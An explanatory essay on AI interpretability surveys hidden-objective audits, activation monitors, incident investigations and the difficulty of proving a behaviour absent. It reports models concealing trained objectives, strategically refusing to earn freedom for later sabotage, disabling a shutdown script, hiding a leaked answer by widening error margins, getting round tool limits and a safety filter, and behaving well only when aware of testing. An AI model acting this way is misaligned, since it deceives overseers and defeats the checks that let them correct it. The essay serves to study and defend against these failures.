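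A few days later, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on the weight-sparse networks defended the larger aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). If we can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it is honest or only pretending to be, each experiment on its outputs gives us a few bits of evidence, like adding a print statement to a faulty program. Understanding the model's internals would be like using a debugger, which shows the program's internal state and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. The researcher also expects people who know why an alignment method works to have some warning before it fails on a new kind of model.

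The OpenAI researcher thinks the field can measure its progress toward full understanding, for example by testing written explanations of features much as Paulo and Belrose did. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. The researcher thinks the zero scores leave plenty of room for progress, and hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small model from 2018. Someone less hopeful could see the scores as a reason to work on something else.

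One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought that full human understanding was unattainable. Answering even one question perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model makes the answer wrong. The commenter saw no reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if it aims only to give more robust answers than other methods do. Another commenter thought the difference would appear when developers acted on their findings. Training a model to stop producing a warning signal encourages it to hide the signal. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade this way, and would let developers correct the cause.

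Later critics worried about where the pragmatic programme leads. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers keep methods that beat simple alternatives on a metric, whether or not those methods produce any understanding. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* contrasts pragmatic work with ambitious work, which might one day guarantee that an AI system is honestly reporting its beliefs. The usual defence is that most progress comes from partial improvements, which can greatly reduce risk.

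The two camps are closer in practice than their titles suggest. Nanda's team want some ambitious work to continue, and the commenter who called full understanding unattainable likes most of the research that the pursuit of it has inspired. They still disagree about how far to trust a partial account, and the answer depends on the task.

### Finding a hidden objective

An auditor looking for a hidden objective needs only one correct guess. Wrong guesses do little harm, because checking a guess is usually easier than coming up with a good one. But if the audit misses the objective, the developer may release a model that still has it.

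The best-known test of this kind used the model that recommended chocolate for soup. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues taught this version of Claude that reward models have 52 biases, all fictional, and trained it to conceal that it was exploiting them. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* (2025), four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights and samples of its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not.

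With sparse autoencoders, researchers found features that were active when the model took its objective into account, even on innocuous requests. Another method didn't involve reading activations. The model had learned not to reveal its objective when writing as the assistant, so the researchers made it write the user's next message, which sometimes revealed the objective.

The contest doesn't show how much the dictionary contributed, because the winning teams had the training data as well as the weights. A small part of that data was obviously suspicious documents, so Nanda's team regard some of the solutions as a fancy text search. They doubt that such a search would work on a model with a real hidden objective.

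Finding out which tools matter takes many attempts, but a human team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore gave the same model to AI agents. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to finding the objective. These repeated attempts are better evidence that looking inside the model helped, but the rates may be lower on other models because the researchers had also used this one to develop the agents.

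Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. None of the tools they compared searched the training data. The agent had 16 attempts per model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

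| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Answers from the model after steering it toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Records of an automatic search for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| The model's continuations of many different openings to its answer | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| The model's continuations of many plain texts | 58.0% |

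The three best tools used a helper model to write a wide range of prompts, and none of these tools used activations. The tools that did use activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

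Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, with one clear exception. Some of the easiest models were skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Using only chat, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder it found it in 8, because features for AI governance and for criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But with each of two prompting tools, it found the behaviour in 15. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. There the sparse autoencoder revealed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

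A stronger investigator might make better use of a clue like that. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the way a tool is set up for the agent matters as much as the method behind it, though this may change as agents become more capable. For now, a failed search is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, an audit that finds nothing should lower that estimate only to about 8%.

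Sometimes a model's objective appears in its written reasoning. In January 2026 Anthropic published an example from a model designed to sabotage the company. When someone told it to deploy a system without authorisation, it wrote that this would serve its hidden goal, but that the request might be a test and refusing might earn it more freedom for real sabotage later. It refused, so an auditor who looked only at its actions would have seen a model following security policy.

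### Watching for a signal

A monitor has to recognise a behaviour whenever it occurs, but nobody has to know how the model produces it. A miss lets one bad action through, and a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. The simplest monitor that uses activations is a probe, a small classifier. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as deceptive and honest answers, and fit a weight w to each activation a:

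score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The constant b adjusts the threshold, and a score above zero triggers the alarm.

One can also build a probe from a few dictionary features. Nanda's team expected such probes to work better on data unlike their training examples, because people could interpret what the probes relied on. This turned out to be mostly false. The team mentions a partial exception, in which Nguyen and colleagues found dictionary features better for detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only text. One likely reason dictionary probes didn't do better overall is that an ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations, including one that the dictionary splits among several features or leaves in its error. The team reduced its work on dictionaries, though it concluded that they are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for. Someone who already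 knows what to look for does better to collect examples of it.

Even so, Anthropic later used a dictionary to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training, according to the model's April 2026 system card. The researchers began with a list of concepts, including deception and unsafe behaviour, and used contrasting examples to find features for each. They regularly sampled the model's work and flagged any sample in which one of these features was more active than in about 99% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged samples into groups and removed those where the model was, for instance, only reading about deception. People then reviewed the groups that looked worst.

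The sorting is essential because 100 features that each independently flagged 1% of samples would together flag 63% of them. The system still found episodes worth knowing about. In one, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the computer's files for the criteria its work would be scored on. In another, the model got around the limits on its tools by opening a different program to run commands.

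Someone reading the right record would have noticed both actions without needing a dictionary. The features helped find the records worth reading, which tracing single runs can't do by itself.

A monitor can also detect things that the model's text doesn't contain. Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested, combining probes with written descriptions of its activations, which were produced by a method similar to that of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. After excluding scenarios that mentioned testing, Anthropic found signs of this awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, most of which had no mention of it in the text. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous, and the remaining 83.0% contained no signs of it.

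Sharkey's figure of 99.99% applies once developers use a monitor to train the model. Suppose a model gives 1,000 deceptive answers, and a monitor catches the 950 that use one mechanism but none of the 50 that use another. If training removes 940 of those 950, detected deceptions fall by 99%. But 60 deceptive answers remain, and the monitor catches only 10 of them. Training might also make the second mechanism more common, since nothing penalises it. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it had found with its monitor, but never used feature activity directly as a training signal.

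### Explaining one incident

Someone investigating an incident has to explain only one run. If they get it wrong, the developer will fix the wrong thing and the incident may happen again.

Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and had been told that asking for the next problem would shut it down before it had finished them all. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. Its chain of thought suggested that what looked like self-preservation was confusion, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They ended the investigation there, without looking at any activations.

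The changed prompt matters as much as the chain of thought, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be false. The explanation also may not apply to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

In other incidents, activations revealed more than the model's written reasoning did. An early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". The model wrote that phrase in its reasoning, so a reader could have found the cover-up there. The dictionary helped show whether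 the search itself was an accident. Anthropic found no worrying features active while the model wrote the search, but strong activity in features for cheating once it saw the answer, which suggests that the search was accidental.

The evidence was less clear in another case. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned to have the user add it instead. Features for secrecy and for violating policy were active, but the written descriptions of its activations suggested that it considered the plan legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the model getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong. In June 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 drew on Anthropic's interpretability work to report that Mythos 5 was aware that its reckless actions crossed a line. The earlier case is a reason to ask what "aware"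 means here.

### Removing a behaviour

Removing something is harder than finding it, because one missed copy may be enough to bring it back. Suppose a model stores a dangerous fact in five places, and a search has a 90% chance of finding each. The search will almost certainly find at least one, which is all an auditor needs to report the problem. But it will find all five only 59% of the time. If the developer misses one, people will wrongly believe the model no longer knows the fact.

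According to Nanda's team, dictionaries have given poor results at removing knowledge, although they might have helped by supplying a list of what to delete. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place. The team had earlier found that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, and that deleting it makes the model answer them. That is an impressive success for partial understanding, but it also means that anyone with the weights can undo the safety training by removing one direction.

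More recently, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove only the tendency to confess from the *AuditBench* models. Both methods made confessions much rarer. But even after the stronger training, the agent still identified the behaviour in 82.6% of attempts on the models that had learned from documents, when they continued plain text instead of answering questions. Those models could probably still write texts like the documents. The stronger training left fewer traces in the models that had learned from conversations, but they still had the behaviour.

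Steering a model away from a tendency requires knowing what a feature does, which its label may not predict. When Mythos Preview was searching a computer's memory for passwords and similar credentials, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When Anthropic weakened the feature, the model did the task by ordinary means. But strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model noticed the danger and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase in a feature's strength made bad behaviour more common, but a larger increase made it less common. Steering the model toward calm made it more destructive, apparently because it deliberated less before acting.

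Developers more often remove tendencies by further training. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude, working on its own, trained models to score better on public benchmarks of failures such as deception and flattery. A better score shows only that a model misbehaves less in the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect record in Anthropic's tests until researchers suppressed its awareness that it was being tested.

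An improvement in one model doesn't always carry over to the next. Anthropic believed that destructive actions were much rarer and less severe in the final version of Mythos Preview than in earlier versions. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that it was slightly less aligned overall than Mythos Preview.

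### What looking inside added

None of these successes used a short account of a whole model. The dictionary for Mythos Preview compresses the activations of a single middle layer, and the other methods used even less.

| What researchers learned or did | What they used from inside the model | Could they have done it from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hidden objective in the 2025 contest | Dictionary features, in some cases | Probably, with the training data |
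| Found the skepticism about AI regulation | Dictionary features | Yes, and more reliably |
| Revealed misbehaviour that Sonnet 4.5 avoided in tests | One direction | Perhaps, with tests realistic enough to pass for real use |
| Measured Mythos Preview's unspoken awareness of tests | Probes and written descriptions | Not from its words alone |
| Explained the leaked answer | Dictionary features and written descriptions | In part, from its written reasoning |
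| Explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown | Nothing | Yes, they did |

These cases also give little support to the enumerative view, because nobody needed a complete list of features. They fit the microscope view best. Looking inside a model helped most when its words and actions gave no sign of what the researchers wanted to know, such as whether it was aware of being tested.

This is weak evidence against the compression view, since nobody has a short account of a large model to use. Such an account might have helped with one task, which was explaining why some kinds of misbehaviour had become more common in Mythos Preview during the later stages of training. Anthropic couldn't trace the change to particular features, partly because the same feature had different effects at different stages. In some cases the researchers found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases and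 commands.

The table also contains only what researchers found. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

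## What it takes to show that a behaviour is absent

An auditor who finds a hidden objective has finished the job. A developer who wants to promise that a model will never write a deliberate security hole into a user's code has a different kind of job, because the promise is an absence claim:

for every input x in the range R, the model's output on x does not show behaviour B

A single input that makes the model show behaviour B refutes the claim that B is absent. If no tested input produces B, that can establish the claim only if the tests covered every input the claim applies to.

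Features have the same asymmetry. Suppose an auditor finds a feature that responds to an odd phrase and feeds a circuit for writing insecure code. If the auditor types the phrase and the model writes insecure code, the claim that the behaviour is absent is false. The auditor has to test the phrase because a feature that does harm when researchers activate it artificially may never become active on a real input. If the auditor instead reads a million features and they all look harmless, the claim still depends on the features the auditor hasn't read.

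If a network has few enough possible inputs, we can show that a behaviour is absent by running the network on all of them. This is feasible for the modular addition network, which has only 12,769 input pairs. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to test.

### What a million clean tests show

If a model misbehaves on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random tests are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million tests, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million, so a million clean tests show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 3,000 cases. To show with the same confidence that a billion uses would produce at most one case on average, the developer needs about 3 billion clean tests. To show that the chance of even one case is at most 1%, the developer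 needs about 300 billion.

Testing gives almost no information about probabilities far below this limit. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that n tests nearly always miss a behaviour whose probability p is much smaller than 1/n, so they can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the tests. If real use makes no input more than K times as likely as it was in testing, the rate in real use is at most K times the rate in testing. For a modest change in the mix of customers, K might be 10, which would raise the bound to 30 in a million. If someone who knows a secret phrase uses it, K is so large that the bound is useless. Five particular words in the right order come up by chance about once in 3 × 10²³ tries, so a tester running a billion random prompts a second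 would need about ten million years to find them.

### Four things a list has to get right

Elhage and colleagues hoped to replace "for all inputs" with "for all features". That works if four things are true:

- The list contains every feature that could play a part in the behaviour.
- Each label is right for all inputs, including those that nobody looked at when writing it.
- The auditor knows what the features do in combination.
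- Whatever the list leaves unexplained is harmless.

There is good evidence that the lists are incomplete. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. To look for a feature for each borough, the researchers gave the model a prompt containing the borough's name, took the five most active features, and had Claude describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions picked out that borough in particular. They found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 out of 32.

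Dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a dictionary with N features in use is more likely than not to include a concept only if the concept comes up at least about once in N words of text. The dictionary of 34 million had only about 12 million features in use; the other 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. (Reading only the features in use would take 17 working years instead of 47.) A trigger phrase may come up much less often than once in a billion tokens. Even for a concept that comes up that often, the researchers would expect to need about a billion features in use, and perhaps proportionally more training data.

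A model can represent something even if the dictionary has no feature for it. The researchers point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State would be enough to identify New York City. This is a fair defence of the dictionary as a description of the model's activations, but it makes the auditor's job harder. If a model can represent Croydon by combining "south London" with "large town", it may also be able to represent a forbidden plan by combining features that look harmless, so the auditor has to know about the combinations as well.

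Newer figures don't suggest that complete lists are close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 12 million features would be about 1% of them. The 2024 dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in activations at one layer. Reconstructions from the written descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced in 2026 captured 60% to 80% of the variance. The two figures come from different models and methods, but in both cases the unexplained share is too large for an auditor to ignore.

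A feature can be active when the concept in its label is absent, or inactive when the concept is present. Researchers have mostly measured only the first kind of failure, but a claim that something is absent depends on ruling out the second. Templeton and colleagues could check whether a concept is present when its feature is active. They had more trouble checking whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, partly because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept. One feature they found responds to misspelled variable names, division by zero and other mistakes in code, in several programming languages. "Code error" is a reasonable label for it, but they suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error, so code that leaves this feature inactive could still contain many mistakes.

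A commenter on Neel Nanda's 2025 post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they can run that part and throw away the rest, including any circuit for deception in it. They would then no longer need to show that the unexplained part is harmless. Another commenter replied that existing explanations cover something like 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they describe. Nanda's main worry was whether anyone could reach 99.9%. He also doubted that the understood part would be free of hidden problems, since the exact strengths of the features could carry information that their labels leave out, and many rules of thumb that each make sense might do something unexpected together. The proposal is sound in principle, but when Paulo and Belrose ran one layer of a small model from written labels, the model predicted text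 about as badly as it did without that layer.

### Would a shorter account help?

On the compression view, a list of millions of features is too long to give understanding. We can use ordinary software to test whether length is what prevents us from showing that a behaviour is absent.

A type checker is a program that examines other programs before they run. Programmers declare what each function accepts and returns. One function might take a number and return half of it, while another takes a person's name and prints a greeting. The checker reads the code line by line and reports an error if a line passes the halving function's result to the greeting function. If it finds no errors, the program will not make this kind of mistake on any input. A program with a million lines takes roughly a thousand times as long to check as one with a thousand lines, and nobody has to summarise what the whole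 program does.

This works because the checker has every line, and because parts of the program can affect each other only in ways the programmers declared. In C, one part of a program can accidentally overwrite another part's memory, so the guarantee no longer holds. The checker also rejects some harmless programs, such as one whose faulty line never runs. But a million-line program that passes still meets the standard for showing absence. This supports the enumerative view, because it shows that a very long account can establish that a behaviour is absent when it is checked piece by piece.

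A short account of a system can fail to show that a behaviour is absent. For example, one rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating the rule from 27 gives a sequence that climbs as high as 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 steps. Lothar Collatz conjectured in the 1930s that every starting number eventually reaches 1, which means that no starting number fails to. Although the rule fits in a sentence, mathematicians spent more than eighty years on the conjecture without finding a proof. John Conway showed in 1972 that no program can answer this question for every rule of the same general kind.

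So a short account is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that a behaviour is absent, though it can help. The argument that only 0 gives 0 when added to itself, modulo 113, took one line because it used the rule for addition.

As with the type checker's program, all of a network's weights are available, so an account at the level of weights leaves nothing out. But training doesn't restrict how the parts interact, and a checker that treats them one at a time misses how they are related. Suppose two units each copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a checker that tracks only the range of each unit concludes that it lies between −1 and 1. In a large network such errors accumulate, as they do in compact proofs.

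Developers can impose restrictions during training or from outside the network. Weight-sparse training gives each neuron only a few connections, which should make it easier to check the network piece by piece but makes the network much less efficient. An external filter that deletes a certain word guarantees that users never see it, whatever the model does. Wu and Hilton note that such filters are easy for single words, but that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or plans carried out over many steps, which no simple filter can recognise.

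Language models also have a counterpart to the Collatz problem. A model writes one token, adds it to its input and runs again, often thousands of times. Even with a short, exact account of a single run, we might not know what ten thousand runs would lead to. A single run always goes through the same number of layers and then stops, so a computer could settle any claim that a behaviour is absent from it by trying every input. The only obstacle is the amount of computation this would take.

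### The cost of checking every input

Units in a network can work as logic gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a unit that outputs x + y − 1 when that is positive, and 0 otherwise, computes "x and y", and a unit that outputs 1 − x computes "not x". A network of such units can compute any logical formula, so a fast general method for showing that a network never outputs 1 could also show that a formula is never true. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, which is roughly the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

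Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this kind of argument to compare types of model. In their example, a journal's software rejects a paper and tells its author that any paper with more than 10 pages in small type would be rejected, whatever its content. A computer can check that explanation quickly if the software is a decision tree, but for a neural network the check is "coNP-complete", meaning it is as hard as showing that a logical formula is never true. A claim that a behaviour is absent is the extreme case, because it fixes nothing about the input and so must hold for every input.

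Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, found that some questions are easier to answer about a single decision than about the whole model, but others are not. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, "hard" means coNP-complete, and "harder" means complete for the next level of difficulty in complexity theory.

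| Question about a neural network | For one decision | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Do these facts settle the answer, whatever the other facts are? | Hard | Hard |
| Can some set of at most k facts settle the answer? | Harder | Hard |
| Is this fact irrelevant? | Harder | Hard |
| Would changing this fact alone change the answer? | Fast | Hard |

Some questions get easier for the model as a whole because there is only one smallest set of facts that always settles the answer. An auditor can find it by going through the facts in any order and dropping each one if the remaining facts still settle the answer. With 100 facts, that takes 100 calls to a program that checks networks. A single decision, by contrast, may have around 10²⁹ different minimal sets, and the auditor may have to search among them for the smallest.

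Legal questions often depend on whether a fact is irrelevant, for instance whether an applicant's gender never changes the decision. Bassan and colleagues show that this kind of absence can be hard to establish even for a model that just adds up weighted facts and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose all the weights are whole numbers and one fact has a weight of 1. That fact matters only if some combination of the other weights adds up to exactly one less than the threshold. With a hundred other facts and very large weights, there is no known fast way to rule that out. So even if each of the 101 weights has a clear meaning, we may not be able to tell whether the fact ever changes the decision.

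A refutation is also quick to check, because anyone can run the network on the input that triggers the behaviour. But if NP ≠ coNP, a somewhat stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, some networks that never misbehave have no reasonably short proof that they never do. No one could turn even a perfect explanation of such a network into a usable proof.

All of this depends on unproved conjectures, and one well-known conjecture of this kind was recently proved false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, but P ≠ NP remains open.

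The entries in the table are theorems comparing the difficulty of one problem with that of another, and they don't rest on the ETH. Concluding that "hard" questions have no fast method requires assuming that P ≠ NP, and concluding that "harder" questions really are harder requires the similar assumption that the levels of difficulty don't merge. Barceló and colleagues also gave evidence that deep networks are harder to interpret than shallow ones. For example, finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for ones with 6. That result assumes that the levels of a different hierarchy are distinct, which the refutation doesn't contradict either.

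The refutation of the ETH removes the support for more exact lower limits on running time. Pilipczuk's *ETH and SETH lower bounds* (2017) explained why researchers wanted the hypothesis. The best known method for finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once takes time that grows like 1.657ⁿ. P ≠ NP rules out a method whose time grows like a fixed power of n, but not one whose time grows like 2^√n. The ETH would rule out both. Paper Notes' *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* summarises work from 2026 that applied the hypothesis to neural networks. One question there is whether a network's output is ever positive, which is the simplest form of an absence claim. Known methods take time that grows like nᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. The work's lower limits on running time assumed the ETH, so they have lost that support.

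Even a much faster method could be too slow for large networks. If a method took 2^√n steps, a problem with 1,000 yes-or-no variables would need about 3 billion steps instead of 10³⁰¹. But a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 16,000 bits to write down, and 2^√16,000 is about 10³⁸, without counting the variables needed to describe what happens inside the network. These are all results about the worst case, however, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. A trained network might be much easier to check than the hardest network of its size, unless someone has deliberately hidden something in it.

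### Searching for a failure and estimating its rate

If nobody can prove that a behaviour is absent, the developer can search for an example of it or estimate how likely one is. A search may miss an example that exists, and an estimate may be too high or too low with no sign of the error. A valid proof guarantees its conclusion for the network it covers, but compact proofs have so far covered only very small networks.

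Wu and Hilton, working at ARC, compared search and estimation on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or capital letters representing a scream. The rare event was the model predicting one particular token. They ran each model 4.3 billion times to find tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

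The search methods, known as importance sampling, look for inputs that produce the token and sample them more often, then weight each success to correct for this. If the search makes an input 100,000 times as likely to be sampled, each success with that input counts as 1/100,000 of a success.

The main estimation method estimates how likely the model is to produce the token without searching for an input that triggers it. It records the model's last activations on a sample of inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial records that would produce the token.

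Both kinds of method beat random sampling, and search did better than estimation. Wu and Hilton still see more promise in estimation, because search can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a given code. It is still easy to estimate that a random input produces that code with a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

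That example also shows a limit of estimation. Suppose someone trains a model to misbehave when the hash of its input has a certain value. The estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ is correct for random inputs but gives no protection against the person who chose the trigger. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability to everything the model might receive in real use, and defining catastrophe so strictly that a model wouldn't meet the definition by accident. The estimates would then have to be extremely small. By the earlier rule about K, if real use made some inputs 10¹⁵ times as likely as in that distribution, a limit of one failure in a billion uses would require an estimate below 10⁻²⁴.

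Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and tokens. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no suitable input and estimated the probability as exactly zero. In an audit, that mistake would be dangerous because it looks just like the result the developer hoped for. Wu and Hilton had dealt with the zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The method of combining parts avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

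Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. It starts with many artificial activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If one in ten passes each of nine rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more, and some were much too low. Parulekar and Liu traced the worst underestimates to their formula for the distribution of activations, which didn't match the model's real activations at the extremes.

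Which method is best depends on which mistakes matter most. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

penalty = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under this penalty, the method that overestimates beat the new one. When the two kinds of error counted about equally, the new method won on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. The uneven penalty seems right for a claim that something never happens, because a false alarm leads to more checking, while a missed failure leads to the release of a model that has it.

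These experiments concern single tokens from small models. Parulekar and Liu mention a 2026 study by Angell and colleagues that comes closer to real misuse. It estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer to one fixed question. Angell and colleagues steered the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then corrected for the steering, much as importance sampling does. Their method works on whole answers rather than single tokens, but the auditor has to choose the question.

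ARC's work on random networks is an early example of estimating the probability of a rare event without sampling or searching for it. One test in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* was to estimate how often a value inside the network exceeded a high threshold. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs, the method had an error of less than 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of arithmetic was less accurate than guessing zero. The method remained more accurate than its rivals until events were nearly 10,000 times too rare for sampling to detect. A developer could in principle train a network to lower such an estimate, and so make a disaster less likely without having seen one. But the method's guarantees apply only to untrained networks.

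### Scans, guarantees and safety cases

In 2025 Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of detecting many kinds of problem, including lying and the pursuit of power. Amodei would have bet strongly that interpretability would get there within 5 to 10 years, and gave Anthropic's goal as reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027. A scan that detects 95% of problems would be extremely valuable, but a clean result from it would not show that a model has no problems. In the same essay, Amodei went further and suggested that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), which would have to hold for every input.

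In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that a common case for relying on interpretability holds it to a more lenient standard than tests of behaviour. The case, which Nanda once accepted, is that a deceptive model can tell its developers what they want to hear, but faking its internal workings would be much harder. Nanda objects that interpretability tools also make errors, and that there are no known right answers to check their results against. On proving that a model has no circuits for deception, Nanda asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?"

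In an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and didn't expect any other method to either. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda recommended a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Three methods that each miss a tenth of deceptive models would together miss only one in a thousand if their failures were independent, but would still miss a tenth if they all failed on the same models. Interpretability is therefore worth including mainly because it may fail in different cases from behavioural tests.

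Nanda made an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI researchers could, for example, examine every feature in detail. By late 2026 that is easier to imagine. The researchers could examine every feature on the list, but not those missing from it, and the developer would have to trust the researchers.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their tone suggests. Nanda later added a note to the post acknowledging that Amodei's essay hadn't claimed interpretability was the only reliable path. Both expect interpretability to catch some problems that other methods miss, though Amodei was much more hopeful about how many. In the 2026 audits, tools that read activations often did no better than ordinary chat, which suggests that Nanda's caution was justified.

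Amodei also expected scans to become a key part of how developers test and release their most capable models. Since then, developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI introduced them in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), along with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. The safeguards it describes include training its frontier models without live internet access and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Both limit the damage a model could do, regardless of what happens inside it. They resemble the type checker's restrictions on how parts of a program interact, but they restrict the connections between the model and the world.

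Anthropic's estimates of catastrophic risk are also weaker than a claim that a behaviour is absent. They are degrees of confidence, which evidence from inside a model can raise or lower without showing what the model does on every input.

Even when a model is contained, questions about its internals remain. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them, and those tests are only as good as the models' effort. A model that wanted to get out might find a gap and not report it. Ruling that out completely would require showing that the model has no such motive. Building a monitor that caught most such cases would require much less, and the developer could use it to identify which test results to distrust.
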